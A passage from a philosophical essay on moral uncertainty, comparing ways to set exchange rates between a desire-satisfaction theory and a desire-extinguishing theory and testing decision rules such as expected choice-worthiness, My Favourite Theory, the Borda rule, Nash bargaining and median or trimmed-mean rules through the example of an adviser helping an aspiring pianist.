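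The third anchor is the disputed choice. The theories disagree about whether fulfil or extinguish is better, but we could suppose that the choice matters equally on both. The gap between the options is 1 on the satisfaction theory and c on the extinguishing theory, so k = 1/c and the system follows whichever theory it finds more credible. Range normalization gives the same result when fulfil and extinguish are the only options. This is an odd anchor to call shared, because neither theory includes the judgment that the choice matters as much on the other. Someone who uses it is applying equal say to a single choice.

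| Anchor | k | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frustration against no desire | 1 | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| relief when a desire is fulfilled | 2/(1 − c) | 0.182 | 0.667 | 0.947 | no scale |
| the disputed choice | 1/c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The columns for c show the threshold credence in the satisfaction theory above which the system should fulfil the desire. This threshold is always twice as high under the second anchor as under the first. If c is 0.5 and the system's credence is 0.6, it should help the woman reach the stage under the first and third anchors, but help her stop wanting to under the second. At a credence of 0.4, it should help her reach the stage only under the first anchor.

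The second anchor gives strange results as c approaches 1. At c = 0.99, fulfilling a desire does almost nothing for the woman on the extinguishing theory, yet k is 200, so a frustrated desire is two hundred times as bad on that theory as on the satisfaction theory. The anchor scales up a difference that is trivial on the extinguishing theory to match the largest difference on the satisfaction theory, which scales up everything else on the extinguishing theory by the same factor. In general, a theory gains influence when the anchor is a difference that matters little on that theory.

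The choice of anchor also affects how to handle doubt about c. Suppose the system divides its credence in the extinguishing theory evenly between a version with c = 0 and one with c = 0.5. With the first anchor, it can use the average, 0.25. With the second, k is 2 for the first version and 4 for the other, so k × c is 0 and 2 respectively. The average of k × c is 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Averaging c first would give a threshold of 0.4, which is wrong because it ignores the different scales of the two versions.

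### Why agreement isn't enough

Sepielli once proposed that two theories agree about three options, A, B and C, if the ratio of the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C is the same on both theories. On this proposal, the gap between A and B then has the same size on both.

MacAskill and colleagues show that the test contradicts itself. They compare utilitarianism, which here adds up years of life, with a form of prioritarianism (the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off) that adds up the square roots of each person's years. Annie and Betty are both sixteen, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Both theories imply that saving a second person is as great an improvement as saving the first, so the test equates 25 − 16 = 9 utilitarian units with √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit. But if both women were sixty-four, it would equate the same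 9 utilitarian units with √73 − √64, or about 0.54 prioritarian units, making a prioritarian unit worth nearly 17 utilitarian units instead of 9. (MacAskill and colleagues round 0.54 to 0.5 and get 18.) Sepielli has since withdrawn the proposal because of this objection.

The same thing happens with the pianist's theories. If someone with no desires gains one frustrated desire and then another, their welfare falls by 1 each time on both theories, so the steps pass the test and k is 1. If the two desires are then fulfilled one at a time, each step raises welfare by 2 on the satisfaction theory and by 1 − c on the extinguishing theory. These steps are also equal on each theory, so they pass the test too, but now k is 2/(1 − c), which is never less than 2. The first two anchors therefore pass the same test but can't both be right.

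The test gives an even worse result with the third anchor. Suppose we give someone one new fulfilled desire and then another. Each adds 1 on the satisfaction theory and subtracts c on the extinguishing theory, so the ratio between the two steps is again the same on both theories. The test would then equate a gain of 1 with a loss of c, making k negative and reversing everything the extinguishing theory recommends. The third anchor avoids this only by equating the sizes of the two gaps and ignoring their direction.

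### What could justify an anchor

One possible justification for an anchor is that it is part of what words like "good" and "bad" mean. Sepielli briefly suggests that paradigm cases might define a unit of choice-worthiness, much as a metal cylinder, the International Prototype Kilogram, might define the kilogram. Wanting something in vain could then be the unit of harm, and anyone who talked about harm would have to give it the same value.

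MacAskill and colleagues object that theories disagree too much for this to work in general. An egoist and a utilitarian, for instance, disagree widely about how much worse it is to kill for fun than to listen to music. A similar objection applies to using frustrated desire as the anchor. A teacher who says that craving is far worse than most people realise is making an intelligible claim, even if she is mistaken. If frustration defined the unit, her claim would make no sense, like the claim that the standard kilogram weighs more than a kilogram.

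A better approach is to ask whether the theories give the same reasons. Tarsney looks for shared principles strong enough to support a comparison between two theories. If pleasure and beauty are valuable according to one theory, and beauty and knowledge according to another, we would expect the reasons to promote beauty to be equally strong on both, unless something explains a difference.

For the pianist, this means asking why frustration is bad on each theory. On the satisfaction theory, a frustrated desire is bad because the world isn't as she wants it to be. On antifrustrationism, it is bad for the same reason, and the two theories differ only on whether getting what she wants is a positive good. This strongly supports the first anchor when c = 0. It also counts against the second anchor, because half of the satisfaction theory's gain of 2 is a positive good that the antifrustrationist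 denies.

When c is above 0, a frustrated desire is bad in two ways on the extinguishing theory. If the two add up, the desire itself accounts for c of the badness and its frustration for the other 1 − c. On the satisfaction theory, only the frustration is bad. If the theories agree only on how bad the frustration is, then k = 1/(1 − c), and the decision rule is to fulfil the desire if p exceeds c. At c = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5, halfway between the first and second anchors. A frustrated desire is then twice as bad on the extinguishing theory as on the satisfaction theory, because the desire itself adds as much badness as its frustration.

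On the pure cessation view, frustration itself does no harm, since the woman would be just as badly off if her desire were fulfilled. Wanting in vain is still worse than not wanting on both theories, but for unrelated reasons. Someone who blames ignorance, as some Buddhist authors do, or a false belief about what is good, as the Stoics do, may also accept this verdict for a reason other than the satisfaction theory's. So the first anchor is weakest for the versions of the extinguishing theory most opposed to desire.

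Shared reasons can also conflict once there are more than two theories. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, one theory treats a unit of pleasure as equal to a unit of knowledge, a second treats a unit of knowledge as equal to a unit of beauty, and a third treats a unit of beauty as equal to two units of pleasure. If each value had the same weight in every theory, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that an agent with these beliefs needs some explanation of why one of the values counts for more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, because it assumes that the agent needs beliefs about how theories compare, which is what the sceptic disputes.

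MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, separates the question of what makes a comparison between theories true from the question of how we can tell which comparisons are true. He suggests that common ground can help with the second question even if it doesn't answer the first. His own answer to the first is that choice-worthiness is a property that options have in some amount, as objects have mass, and the later book also defends this view. Just as we can imagine a world like ours in which everything is twice as massive, he argues, there could be two theories that agree on every ranking and ratio, although everything matters twice as much on one as on the other. If so, there are many extinguishing theories that differ only in k, and the system has to decide how credible each is.

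### Changing one's mind in two ways

MacAskill and colleagues think we should answer this question partly by intuition, as we answer other questions in ethics. They describe a woman who values the welfare of her family and friends more than that of strangers, and then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could conclude that her family and friends matter less than she had thought, or that strangers matter more. The resulting theories rank options the same way, but more is at stake on the second. Disappointment would be fitting if she adopts the first, and perhaps a new feeling of connection with strangers if she adopts the second.

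An adviser who gives up the satisfaction theory for antifrustrationism could also do so in two ways. The case of Kate and the red tree might persuade her that fulfilled desires were never worth anything. If she still thinks frustration is as bad as before, k would be 1. Or she might still think that fulfilling a frustrated desire does as much good as before, but decide that all of this good is relief from something bad. The difference between frustration and fulfilment would still be 2, but a frustrated desire would now count −2 instead of −1, so k would be 2. These are the first two anchors at c = 0. If she changes her mind in the first way, she should think her past successes were worth less than she supposed, whereas the second way should make her more alarmed about people whose desires are still frustrated.

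This gives an agent who has changed her mind some guidance, since MacAskill and colleagues think she should change her beliefs as little as the new arguments require. The red tree and hypnotist's harpsichord cases are both about whether creating and satisfying a desire benefits anyone. They give no reason to think frustration is worse than a satisfaction theorist believes, so they fit the first route better. But an AI system that has never held either theory has no earlier belief to preserve.

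Choosing the anchor by asking which advice to the pianist sounds right would be circular. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection to Ross's proposal that facts about what an uncertain agent should do determine how theories compare. They imagine a woman who has 20 per cent credence in Peter Singer's view that she should give much of her money to the poor. It seems right for her to give, but only because we already have some idea of how much is at stake if Singer is correct.

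If the system can't choose an anchor, it might split its credence between several exchange rates and use the average, but the result depends on which theory's scale it holds fixed. Suppose c is 0.5 and the system thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 4. If it holds the satisfaction theory fixed, the average k is 2.5, and it should fulfil the desire only if its credence in the satisfaction theory is above 0.556. If it holds the extinguishing theory fixed, a unit of the satisfaction theory is worth either 1 or 0.25 units of the extinguishing theory, which averages 0.625, and the threshold falls to 0.444. With equal credence in the two theories, the system should therefore extinguish the woman's desire under the first calculation and fulfil it under the second. So the system needs to know which theory's stakes it is unsure about, as well as how probable each rate is.

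### Average and total utilitarianism

The conflict between anchors also arises for theories unrelated to desire. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* discusses a policy that would quadruple the population but halve average welfare. Total utilitarianism favours the policy and average utilitarianism opposes it, and it isn't obvious under which theory the wrong choice would be worse.

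Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, considers a policy that would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion. Suppose each person's welfare falls from 1 to 0.5, so that total welfare rises from 6 billion to 12 billion and average welfare falls by 0.5. If a unit of total welfare is worth the same as a unit of average welfare, an agent should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in the average view, a conclusion Hedden calls crazy.

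He gets his unit by assuming that the theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, where the total and the average are equal. We could instead assume that they agree about worlds with n people. Raising everyone's welfare by 1 in such a world adds 1 to the average and n to the total, so a unit of average welfare is now worth n units of total welfare. The agent should oppose the policy when her credence in the average view, multiplied by 0.5n, is greater than her credence in the total view, multiplied by 6 billion.

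| Population on which the theories agree | Credence in the average view needed to oppose the policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999999916% |
| 6 billion (before the policy) | 66.7% |
| 12 billion | 50% |
| 24 billion (after the policy) | 33.3% |
| 10<sup>100</sup> | almost zero |

Anchoring the theories to the population before the policy is as reasonable as anchoring them to the population after it, and these two choices lead to opposite recommendations for anyone whose credence in the average view is 50 per cent. The conflict therefore still arises even if we dismiss the first and last rows as absurd because nobody lives in a world of one person or of 10<sup>100</sup>.

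MacAskill quotes John Broome's remark that averaging an amount of welfare with an amount of welfare per person would be like averaging a distance with a speed. The analogy helps explain what the anchor does. Multiplying a speed by a journey time gives a distance, and multiplying average welfare by the number of people gives total welfare. Simply picking a population size for the comparison is like picking a journey time without knowing anything about the journey.

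### How an anchor lets in fanaticism

An anchor does not limit how much influence a theory can have. On the near-absolutist view, a lie is justified only by a benefit as great as saving 10<sup>100</sup> lives. If a life has the same value on this view as on utilitarianism, even a one-in-a-million credence in the view makes an ordinary lie as bad in expectation as losing 10<sup>94</sup> lives.

The result is very different if the lie is equally bad on both theories. Suppose that on utilitarianism a lie is as bad as losing a hundredth of a life. On the near-absolutist view, a life then has only 10<sup>−102</sup> of the value it has on utilitarianism. The near-absolutist view therefore has almost no influence on the decision, and the agent should lie to save ten people. With either anchor, it remains true on the near-absolutist view that avoiding a lie matters vastly more than saving a life.

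In a similar case about desire, suppose an ascetic view assigns −1 to a frustrated desire, 0 to a fulfilled desire, and a million to complete liberation from desire. A woman has a hundred desires, and the system can either fulfil them all or extinguish them all. Fulfilling them is worth 100 on the satisfaction theory and 0 on the ascetic view. Extinguishing them is worth 0 on the satisfaction theory and a million on the ascetic view. With the first anchor, the system should fulfil her desires only if its credence in the satisfaction theory is above 0.9999. If liberation outweighs any amount of fulfilment, the system should fulfil them only if it is certain of the satisfaction theory.

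If we anchor on the best that each theory can offer this woman, a hundred fulfilled desires are worth as much as liberation, and the threshold falls to 0.5. A frustrated desire is then only one ten-thousandth as bad on the ascetic view as on the satisfaction theory. We can't tell from the ascetic's numbers which anchor to use. The ascetic may think that ordinary frustration is as bad as everyone supposes and that liberation is vastly better than ordinary goods. Or she may think that ordinary frustrations hardly matter, and that people who worry about them are mistaken about what is important.

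MacAskill and colleagues discuss an infinite version of the lying case, in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and has 1 per cent credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong, so not lying has the higher expected choice-worthiness. Ross suggests that Doug should either accept that he shouldn't lie or give such theories no more than an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. If Doug's credence in such a theory were zero, nothing could ever persuade him of it, even if all his intellectual peers came to agree on it after long reflection. And if he takes infinite wrongs seriously, he should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely bad, so the calculation gives no answer.

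One reply from MacAskill and colleagues is to change the anchor. Doug could give some credence to a scale on which the theories agree about saving a life, and some to one on which they agree about lying. They represent this as credence in two versions of utilitarianism. On the second, saving lives matters as much as the absolutist thinks lying matters. Doug should lie if his credence in this second version is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

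This reply has the same weakness as averaging exchange rates for the pianist. Suppose Doug keeps a single version of utilitarianism and divides absolutism into two versions instead. On one, lying is infinitely worse than the utilitarian thinks, and on the other, it is exactly as bad as the utilitarian thinks. The first version outweighs everything else, however little credence he gives it, so he should not lie.

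### When a theory really does have higher stakes

A different response is to accept that some theories deserve a great deal of influence. MacAskill and colleagues compare the problem to a factual question. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had ruled this out, it would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead. Nobody would have responded by treating the destruction of the planet as less bad than it would be.

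MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to theories about future people. One form of utilitarianism counts only people who already exist, and total utilitarianism also counts those who might exist later. The theories naturally agree about the value of people alive now, of whom there were about 7 billion when the book came out. The expected number of future people may be in the tens of trillions, so the total view will dominate decisions that affect the distant future, even for someone who has little credence in it. They accept this result. They think any remaining worry is about letting tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do, which is also a problem under ordinary factual uncertainty. An agent who shares that worry may prefer to change the decision rule instead of the scale.

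This response is convincing when there is a good reason for the anchor. In Teller's case, the possible outcomes already have a common measure, since a death is equally bad whatever the physics. The two theories about future people give the same reasons for helping those alive now. The ascetic and the satisfaction theorist have much less in common. It would be a mistake to reduce the value of liberation only because it dominates the calculation, but also a mistake to treat a high value as one of the ascetic's convictions when it comes from an anchor she may not accept.

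### Antifrustrationism when fulfilment might fail

The case for the first anchor is strongest when the rival theory is antifrustrationism, because frustration is bad for the same reason on both theories. The exchange rate makes no difference if the system can fulfil the pianist's desire with certainty, but it matters if the attempt might fail.

Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the woman frustrated, while extinguishing the desire is certain to work. As before, the attempt is worth 2q − 1 on the satisfaction theory and −(1 − q) on antifrustrationism. If the system has equal credence in the two theories, it should make the attempt when 2q − 1 is greater than k(1 − q), or

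q > (1 + k)/(2 + k)

The first anchor requires a chance of success above 0.667. Variance normalization over the three original options makes k equal to 1.73 and requires a chance above 0.732. Range normalization makes k equal to 2 and requires a chance above 0.75, as does the second anchor in this case. The third anchor gives no rate for the original options, because the antifrustrationist ranks fulfil and extinguish equally. If we apply it to the risky attempt itself, the system is indifferent at equal credence for any chance of success between 0.5 and 1.

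| Credence in the satisfaction theory | First anchor | Variance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.943 | 0.950 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.544 | 0.550 |

The table shows the chance of success that each method requires. None of these figures can fall below 0.5, because at worse odds extinguishing the desire is better even on the satisfaction theory. The methods therefore differ less here than they did over the ascetic, but an ambitious pianist's chance of success could easily fall between their thresholds. If the system has equal credence in the two theories and she has a 70 per cent chance of success, both statistical methods imply that it should help her give up, whereas the first anchor implies that it should help her try. The first anchor is more plausible in this case, since it doesn't make frustration worse on antifrustrationism merely because that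 theory denies that fulfilment is good.

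## Deciding without a common scale

Each method so far produces an exchange rate between the two theories. Some philosophers think no such rate exists, because it makes no sense to ask whether a difference in value on one theory is larger than a difference on another. If they are right, the pianist's adviser needs a rule that works without an exchange rate.

### The case against comparison

James Hudson argued in one of the first modern articles on moral uncertainty that hedging between theories is impossible because their units are incomparable. Edward Gracely agreed, and MacAskill and colleagues quote his advice to follow the theory most likely to be right, because weighing the importance that rival theories attach to an act is "ultimately meaningless and fruitless". Gustafsson and Torpman also reject such comparisons, and Broome thinks they are almost always impossible.

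Gracely's reason is that each moral system is its own way of viewing reality. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) illustrates this with a strict theory of duty that recognises only permissions and prohibitions, and a form of utilitarianism that recognises only better and worse outcomes. It is hard to see what scale these two theories could share.

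The pianist's theories are much closer together. Both are about a person's welfare, concern the same desires, and rank wanting in vain below not wanting. They disagree about whether a desire can ever have positive value. Comparisons seem easiest when two views differ on a single issue like this. MacAskill and colleagues give the example that killing animals is a far more serious wrong if animals have rights like ours than if they don't. Most people would accept this without asking about units.

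Hedden's argument that no choice of unit can help also has less force here than in his own case, the choice between total and average utilitarianism. There, for a given fall in average happiness, the average view swamps the total view if the population grows a little, and the total view swamps the average view if the population grows a lot, because only the total view's stakes grow with the population. But if the adviser fulfils n equally strong desires instead of extinguishing them, the gain is n on the satisfaction theory and the loss is cn on the extinguishing theory, so the ratio is the same however many desires there are. Hedden's problem would return if the satisfaction theory measured the proportion of desires satisfied, since its stakes could then never exceed 1.

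The most general argument against comparing theories on a common scale is that a theory is nothing more than its ranking of gambles, which leaves its unit arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would rule out comparisons we make all the time. For example, we understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. A sceptic could say that stealing has only moved down Laura's ranking of acts, but a change of rank doesn't explain why hedging often seems sensible, as when someone gives up chicken because eating it might be seriously wrong, though she thinks it probably isn't.

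The strength of the sceptics' case about the pianist depends on c. Frustration is bad for the same reason under both theories when c = 0, but not when c = 1 (the pure cessation view), so their case is strongest where the exchange rate matters most.

### My Favourite Theory

Gracely's advice, now known as *My Favourite Theory*, is to act on the theory in which one has most credence and ignore the others. Under this rule, the adviser should help the pianist reach the stage if p is above 0.5, and help her stop wanting to if p is below 0.5.

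Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose p is 0.4. If the adviser treats the extinguishing theory as one theory with credence 0.6, it should extinguish the desire. If it treats the versions with c = 0.5 and c = 1 as two theories with credence 0.3 each, the satisfaction theory becomes its favourite, and it should fulfil the desire.

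A variant called *My Favourite Option* avoids this by picking the option most likely to be best. Extinguishing is best on both versions, so its total probability of being best is 0.6 however the adviser divides them. But both rules ignore how the theories rank the other options. MacAskill and colleagues describe a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent, while a crowd outside is ready to riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, acquit him or order a retrial, which would make a riot much less likely.

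| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| utilitarianism | 0.35 | convict, retrial, acquit |
| common-sense morality | 0.34 | retrial, acquit, convict |
| a theory of strict duties | 0.31 | acquit, retrial, convict |

Under both rules, she should convict an innocent man, even though conviction ranks last on theories that together have 65 per cent of her credence. A retrial ranks first or second on every theory.

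The pianist's case shows a further problem. Suppose c is 0.01 and p is 0.49. On the extinguishing theory, a fulfilled desire is only a hundredth as bad as a frustrated one. On the satisfaction theory, losing the desire gives up half the difference in value between the worst option and the best. Under My Favourite Theory, the adviser should still extinguish the desire. The adviser can know both facts without comparing the theories, so incomparability doesn't justify ignoring them. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney makes the same objection to My Favourite Option, which ignores how far an option falls short of the best.

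### The Borda rule

MacAskill proposed in 2016 that an agent use a voting rule. On each theory, an option's *Borda score* is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. In the judge's case, the totals are 0.68 for a retrial, −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

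MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule to rules that look for an option that beats every other one head to head, because these can give perverse results when new evidence comes in. In one of their examples, a military commander must choose among four plans and divides her credence among five theories. After hearing arguments for the fifth theory, she raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. Under one popular head-to-head rule, the winning plan then changes to one that the fifth theory ranks lower, which can't happen under the Borda rule.

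The pianist's options have these scores:

| | fulfil | extinguish | leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction theory | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Extinguishing theory, c = 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Extinguishing theory, c between 0 and 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Extinguishing theory, c = 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

For any c between 0 and 1, fulfilling the desire scores 2p and extinguishing it scores 2(1 − p), so the adviser should fulfil it if p exceeds 0.5. On the pure cessation view, fulfilling the desire scores 2p − (1 − p) and extinguishing it scores 2(1 − p), so p must exceed 0.6. At c = 0, any positive credence in the satisfaction theory is enough to favour fulfilling the desire.

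The required credence therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5 as soon as a fulfilled desire is even slightly bad. It stays there until a fulfilled desire is exactly as bad as a frustrated one, then jumps again. An adviser that moved from c = 0.01 to c = 0.99 would have changed its mind almost completely about fulfilled desires, but it would still give the same advice under this rule.

The Borda rule is meant for *ordinal* theories, which rank options but don't specify the distances between them. Tarsney notes that one can't multiply a position in such a ranking by a probability. The Borda rule can do so only by replacing positions with numbers, which adds information that the ranking didn't contain. The step from first to second becomes equal to the step from second to third, and the two theories get a common unit. Neither theory provides an argument for these cardinal values.

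When options tie, the credence required depends on how the Borda scores are scaled. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that an agent who combines ordinal theories with others should equalize the variance of the Borda scores. If the adviser does this on the pure cessation view, the credence required rises from 0.6 to 0.634. Variance normalization gave the same figure because, with the tie, the Borda scores are the theory's original values on a different scale.

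The rule also has a familiar problem: its threshold depends on which options are listed and how they are counted. On the pure cessation view, the threshold is 0.5 if the adviser can only fulfil or extinguish the desire, and 0.6 if it can also leave the desire frustrated. If the adviser then discovers that it can extinguish the desire by hypnosis as well as by conversation, and counts these as separate options, the threshold falls to 0.571. MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend the rule for theories like the pianist's, which specify how far apart the options are in value.

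### Bargaining between theories

Bargaining theory uses this information but doesn't require a common unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a representative of each theory negotiating over what the agent will do. If the representatives fail to agree, a fallback called the *disagreement point* takes effect. The solution, adapted from John Nash, is the option that maximizes the product of the theories' gains over the fallback, with each gain raised to the power of the agent's credence in that theory. The agent may also choose a lottery between options.

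Suppose that the pianist's desire stays frustrated if the talks fail. Leave scores −1 on both theories, so fulfil represents a gain of 2 on the satisfaction theory and 1 − c on the extinguishing theory. Extinguish represents a gain of 1 on each. If the adviser fulfils the desire with probability λ and otherwise extinguishes it, the product is

(1 + λ)<sup>p</sup> × (1 − cλ)<sup>1 − p</sup>

This is largest when

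λ = p/c − (1 − p)

or at the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. With equal credence and c = 0.5, λ is 0.5, so the adviser should toss a coin between fulfilling the woman's desire and extinguishing it. With equal credence and c = 1, λ is 0 and it should extinguish the desire.

Kaczmarek and colleagues count it as a major advantage that bargaining needs no exchange rate. If we multiply one theory's numbers by ten, every product changes by the same factor and the choice stays the same. But the fallback now sets an exchange rate, because the product counts a small further gain as a fraction of what the theory has already gained over the fallback. At extinguish, both theories have gained 1, so a unit on one counts the same as a unit on the other, before weighting by credence. At fulfil, the satisfaction theory has gained 2 and the extinguishing theory 1 − c, so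 one unit of the extinguishing theory counts for 2/(1 − c) units of the satisfaction theory, again before weighting by credence.

The first two shared anchors, frustration compared with no desire and the relief of a fulfilled desire, each give an exchange rate, which sets a threshold for the adviser's credence in the satisfaction theory. The adviser should extinguish the desire if its credence is below the first threshold, fulfil it if its credence is above the second, and use a lottery if its credence is in between.

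The result depends on the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several, including doing nothing, a lottery that selects each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, and a point that combines the worst available value on each theory. They suggest that it may be better to take these worst values only from the *Pareto-optimal* options, meaning those for which no alternative is better on one theory without being worse on another. For the pianist, the Pareto-optimal options are fulfil and extinguish. The table shows what the adviser should do if its credences are equal.

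| Fallback | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| leave | even lottery | extinguish |
| ten frustrated desires | fulfil | extinguish |
| worst of fulfil and extinguish on each theory | even lottery | even lottery |
| fulfil | fulfil | fulfil |
| extinguish | extinguish | extinguish |

The last two rows hold for any credence short of certainty. If the woman's desire will be fulfilled unless both sides agree otherwise, it will be fulfilled, because no alternative is at least as good as fulfilling it on both theories.

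When people bargain, there is often a fact about what will happen if talks break down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that theories bargain only metaphorically, so there may be no such fact, and we have to choose whichever fallback gives satisfactory results. That is a reasonable way to build a decision rule, but it gives little guidance to an adviser that doesn't already know which results are satisfactory.

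Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more principled fallback. Each representative owns a share of the agent's resources proportional to the agent's credence in the theory, and the fallback is what happens if each uses its share as it likes. Suppose an adviser with a credence of 0.6 in the satisfaction theory has a hundred clients like the pianist and equal resources for each. Under the fallback, the adviser would help sixty to succeed and forty to stop wanting. No agreement could improve on this for both sides, because each extra fulfilled desire is a gain on one theory and a loss on the other.

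With only one client, dividing the resources could be disastrous. If the adviser spends part of its time teaching the woman and the rest talking her out of her ambition, she may end up with neither a career nor peace of mind. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a donor is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the two donations cancel out. Both representatives would rather give everything to a malaria charity, and bargaining has the same result. In the pianist's case, the fallback is "leave" because the compromise fails. With c = 0.5 and p = 0.6, there is then an 80 per cent chance that the adviser will help her succeed, whereas only sixty out of a hundred clients would get that help.

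Some people would find it strange to settle the woman's future by lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar worry about how Nash's solution applies to donors who want to split their money between two causes because they are unsure which matters more. The solution can recommend a split, but it counts giving the whole sum to one cause, chosen by a suitably weighted coin toss, as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that most of these donors would consider the two options equally good.

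The problem is worse without lotteries. On the pure cessation view, with leave as the fallback, fulfilling the desire gains nothing, so its product is zero. The adviser should therefore extinguish the desire even if it is 99 per cent confident in the satisfaction theory. At c = 0.9, it should fulfil the desire only if its credence in the satisfaction theory is above 0.769. Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend bargaining partly because it resists fanaticism, but here one per cent credence in a theory is enough to rule out an option that is no better than the fallback on that theory.

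Bargaining can also give different results depending on whether an agent makes decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between donating to a local homeless charity and donating to work on preventing human extinction. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction. Common-sense morality strongly favours letting the two die and slightly favours the homeless charity.

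| | kill one | let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The first number in each cell is the value on total utilitarianism and the second is the value on common-sense morality. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, taking the worst values as the fallback, she should toss a coin for each, which gives an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both choices at once, she should let the two die and give to prevent extinction, which is worth 9 on both. MEC with a fixed exchange rate doesn't have this problem when the two choices are morally independent.

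In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC. In the version published in 2024, they called it an open question whether bargaining is better than MEC with a statistical normalization.

### Ignoring extreme values

Another approach keeps the theories' numbers but limits the effect of extreme ones. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) developed it in response to cases in which a theory given little credence determines the decision, as can happen with a shared anchor.

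In their main example, a firefighting robot reaches a smoke-filled hallway. The room on the right contains one collapsed person, who will die unless the robot controls the fire. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is an even chance that they are still inside. The robot has time for only one room. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. A theory of strict duties favours the right room, because someone there is certainly in danger.

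| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Theory of duties | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choice-worthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right, although it is 99 per cent confident in the theory that favours going left.

Szabo and colleagues prove that, for any set of theories and options and any credence, however small, one can add a theory with that credence that determines MEC's whole ranking by placing the options far enough apart. They call a rule with this property *Pascalian*, after Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else.

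Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. The *highest median* rule scores each option by its weighted median, the value for which at most half the agent's credence is in theories that give a lower value and at most half is in theories that give a higher one. The *trimmed mean* rule discards the lowest and highest values, up to a chosen share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. If the robot trims 10 per cent at each end, it discards the theory of duties and goes left, as it does under the median rule. Szabo and colleagues prove that no theory or group of theories with less than half the credence can dominate the median. The trimmed mean gives the same protection only against theories with total credence no greater than the share trimmed at each end.

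With only two theories, the weighted median of each option is its value on the more credible theory. The pianist's adviser should therefore fulfil her desire if p is above 0.5 and extinguish it if p is below 0.5, as with My Favourite Theory. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one theory has more than half the credence, the median ignores all the others, however much is at stake on them. The trimmed mean similarly ignores a theory whose credence is at or below the cut-off, and otherwise reduces to MEC. If k is 200, c is 0.5 and the adviser trims 10 per cent, it should fulfil the desire when its credence in the extinguishing theory is 0.10, but extinguish the desire when that credence is 0.11.

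Neither rule helps if the theories are incomparable, because Szabo and colleagues assume that all theories share a scale, including its zero point. MEC needs only a common unit. To see why the zero point matters, suppose the adviser has credence 0.4 in the satisfaction theory, 0.3 in antifrustrationism and 0.3 in the pure cessation view, with k = 1. Fulfil and extinguish then tie with a median of 0. Adding 100 to every value on the last two theories doesn't change MEC's ranking, but it raises the median to 99 for fulfil and 100 for extinguish, so the adviser should extinguish the desire.

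The firefighting robot's choice also depends on the scale. If the robot gave the two theories the same range, the gap between the rooms would be the same on both, and MEC would send it left. Szabo and colleagues say that one can't simply normalize away such differences in magnitude, because some theories really do have higher stakes. But if the theory of duties does have stakes thousands of times higher, ignoring it may be a mistake, and if it doesn't, the problem is the figure of −10,000.

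### The exchange rates these rules imply

An adviser can act as if it had an exchange rate even when its decision rule doesn't include one. If it fulfils the desire when its credence in the desire-satisfaction theory is above t and extinguishes the desire when that credence is below t, its choices match those of MEC with an exchange rate k of t/((1 − t)c). Nash bargaining has two thresholds and recommends a lottery between them, so it corresponds to a range of exchange rates.

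| Rule | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory; highest median | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda rule | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Nash bargaining, with leave as the fallback | 1 to 2.22 | 1 to 4 | 1 upwards |

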